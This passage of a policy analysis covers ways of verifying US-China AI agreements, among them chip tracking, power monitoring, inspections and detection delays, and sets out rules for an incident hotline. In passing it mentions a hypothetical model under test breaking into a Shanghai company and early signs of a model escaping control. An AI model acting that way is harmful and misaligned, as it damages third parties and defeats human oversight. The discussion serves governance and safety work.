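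China would give up more than its rival under a rule limiting the publication of model weights, since nearly all its models are open. Common test methods are therefore a better place to start. Agreeing to warn each other about incidents would be easier still, because neither side would have to restrain its companies.

### What each way of checking would miss

A promise to limit training needs much more intrusive checks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a country uses its declared chips as it claims and that it has no large undeclared supply. The paper draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews to describe six approaches, which are in the first five rows below (whistleblowers and interviews share a row). The other rows come from related research.

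| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What a chip has run | Chips without the feature, and flaws that a supplier has hidden |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Everything at undeclared sites |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of some declared work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The purpose of any extra computing, and undeclared sites |
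| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach that staff know about | A breach by a small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Almost any breach, without the other side's consent | An unknown share, and agencies may be unable to reveal their proof |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what a known site computes |
| Inspections | Which chips are in a building | Buildings nobody thinks to inspect, and changes after the visit |
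| Timing of signals to a chip | Roughly where the chip is | What it is doing, and any chip that does not answer |

The last method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this check as non-invasive, unlike on-site inspection, but less established. It suggests that governments could test such tools on chip exports before relying on them in a safety agreement. China might be slow to trust a tool that the United States had first used to enforce restrictions against it.

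Baker and colleagues think each of their six approaches could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones, and many of them have not been built or tested against a serious opponent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Governments would therefore have to expose more to reach an agreement soon than if they waited for the technology.

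Two proposals try to reduce that exposure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides agreed to rely on satellites and other means of their own. It proposes limiting AI inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. This would protect military secrets, but a government that meant to cheat would probably do so at those sites.

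Hidden sites are the hardest problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how sites become harder to detect as they shrink, measuring size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site equal to 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one equal to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones.

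Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site. Sales records help more, because researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips untraced. They add that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that tried hard might conceal a much larger site.

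Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 1,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and about 79 years to reach 10²⁷, the loosest. A high limit is therefore far easier to check. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a limit that inspectors can enforce may soon be too high to prevent much.

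A state could also spread its hidden chips over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) combines electricity data with random inspections to find such a network. Small sites are hard to spot from outside, but the more of them there are, the more likely a random visit is to find one. Suppose that 10,000 buildings could each hold a hidden site and that an inspector would always recognise one. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, inspectors would have to visit about 2,600 buildings at random if the state used ten of them, but only about 300 if it used 100.

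None of this would stop a country from improving its models without more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitors on declared chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres, and that improvements to training data are hard to detect or even define. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more optimistic about agreements that resemble older ones on sensitive information and dual-use resources. It considers them roughly as verifiable as the older ones, provided the state sharing the information or resources believes the risk of misuse is tolerable.

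### How quickly a breach must come to light

Checks don't have to be perfect to sustain a promise, but they have to work in time. In the four-month testing treaty, a state that cheats gains 2 units in every round before its rival responds and loses 2 units in every round afterwards. If the breach stays hidden for k rounds, and the state values each round at a fraction w of the one before, the gains are worth 2(1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w) and the losses 2wᵏ/(1 − w). The losses are at least as large as the gains when

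wᵏ ≥ 0.5

This gives the earlier figures of 0.71 for a delay of two rounds and 0.84 for four. The breach has to be discovered before the delay halves the value the cheater places on future payoffs.

The same rule applies to calendar time. A government that values next year at 70 percent of this year will keep the treaty if its rival would detect a breach within about 23 months. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* aims to find a hidden network within two years, which would be slightly too slow. If an intense race cuts the value of next year to 25 percent, the rival would have to detect a breach within six months.

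Shallower promises can hold even when cheating takes longer to detect. Under the three-month treaty, a state that cheats gains only 0.5 units a round and later loses 1.5, so the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.25. For any given w, this treaty survives a detection delay twice as long. Governments that cannot check compliance well should therefore promise less at first and raise the standard as detection improves.

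Random inspections catch cheats by chance rather than after a fixed delay. If inspectors have a probability q of finding a continuing breach each round, the four-month treaty holds when w is at least 1/(1 + q). This threshold is 0.5 when detection is certain, as before, 0.67 when the chance is one in two, and 0.91 when it is one in ten. The returns to better inspection diminish quickly, so a programme that catches half of all breaches each round achieves most of what a perfect one would.

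These results assume that nobody makes a false accusation. If retaliation is permanent and each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, two honest states would lose their treaty after 20 rounds on average. They need a step between suspicion and retaliation, such as a right to ask questions and visit the site.

### An incident channel that could work

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 needs far less verification than a limit on training, but it still lacks published rules. In Doha, MI6 chief Metreweli said that countries that disagree about much else could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation" (Pearl, 2026, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*). She also saw an urgent need for ways to keep AI within human control (Holden, 2026, *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril*). Her support carries some weight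 because intelligence services are usually wary of sharing information with China.

Recent research suggests most of the parts of a workable design, though the deadlines below are illustrative.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | An AI system, or the theft of one, endangers lives or essential services, and the effects could reach the other country |
| Who sends it? | Whichever government learns of the danger first |
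| Who answers? | A civilian duty officer at any hour, joined by a technical expert within an hour |
| How fast? | Within one hour if harm has begun or is likely within a day, within 24 hours if the danger seems contained, and monthly for near misses |
| What does the message contain? | The time, the systems affected, how to recognise the problem, what the sender has done and how sure it is |
| What stays out? | Model weights, intelligence sources and blame |
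| What if the alarm is false? | The sender corrects it promptly, and neither side treats the message as an admission of fault |

The trigger is close to the definition that Elmgren and Koh propose in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their definition covers sudden events that need an urgent, large-scale response and excludes slow problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its May 2026 workshop slides *AI Incident Management*, separates attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, such as a model shutting down a hospital. The two kinds of incident need different experts, so the first line of a message should state which kind has occurred.

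A government's deadline for reporting a danger should start when it learns of the danger, since it cannot report what a company has not told it. Companies could still delay telling their government unless each country also sets a deadline for them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the report on the May workshop, lists sharing incident information and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. Elmgren and Koh note that China put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in 2025, but they consider reporting systems underdeveloped in both countries.

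A one-hour deadline is demanding by existing standards, since the telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. To meet the deadline, each duty officer would need standing permission to acknowledge a message and pass it to experts without first asking a political leader. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the AI testing institute for the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for the Chinese side. This arrangement would also keep urgent warnings separate from the trade talks that Bessent and He lead.

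The rules can be applied to the three cases that made "incident" hard to define. If an American model under test broke into a company in Shanghai, the United States would warn China within an hour of hearing from the laboratory. If criminals used a modified Chinese model against a hospital in Ohio, the Americans would probably know first and would send China the technical signs of the attack. The model's developer could then help to find a weakness in it. A civilian channel would not cover the misread military radar. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence lines for such cases.

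Elmgren and Koh would also exclude hostile acts that one side attributes to the other government. In the first hour, nobody may know who is responsible. A message without blame lets both sides contain the damage first and argue about the cause elsewhere. The sender should also be careful with unpatched software flaws, because the receiver could use a full description to mount an attack. The sender can often share a patch or the signs of an attack instead.

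Most alarms may be false even if officials are competent. Suppose they examine 500 suspicious events a year, of which two are serious incidents. If they recognise 90 percent of the serious incidents and wrongly flag 2 percent of the other events, they will raise about 12 alarms, of which only about two will be real. If a second check removed nine in ten false alarms and one in ten real ones, most of the remaining alarms would be real, but the check might take a day. For fast-moving dangers, governments should send a provisional warning at once and confirm or withdraw it after the second check.

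Advance notice can prevent some false alarms. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents and of some planned missile launches. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, cites this agreement and suggests similar notices before large AI training runs or the deployment of new military systems. Laboratories would resist announcing training runs to a competitor, so it might be easier to start with notice of a large cyber exercise. The monthly exchange of near misses could also cover early signs that a model is escaping control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* proposes looking for these signs with methods from intelligence work.

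People close to the Chinese negotiators have asked about consequences for a side that fails to report, but Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable duties. A penalty would be hard to apply because the accuser would have to prove that the other government knew of the danger and chose to stay silent. Routine use of the channel is easier to check. The two governments could send each other a test message every month at an unannounced hour and publish how many they answered within 30 minutes.
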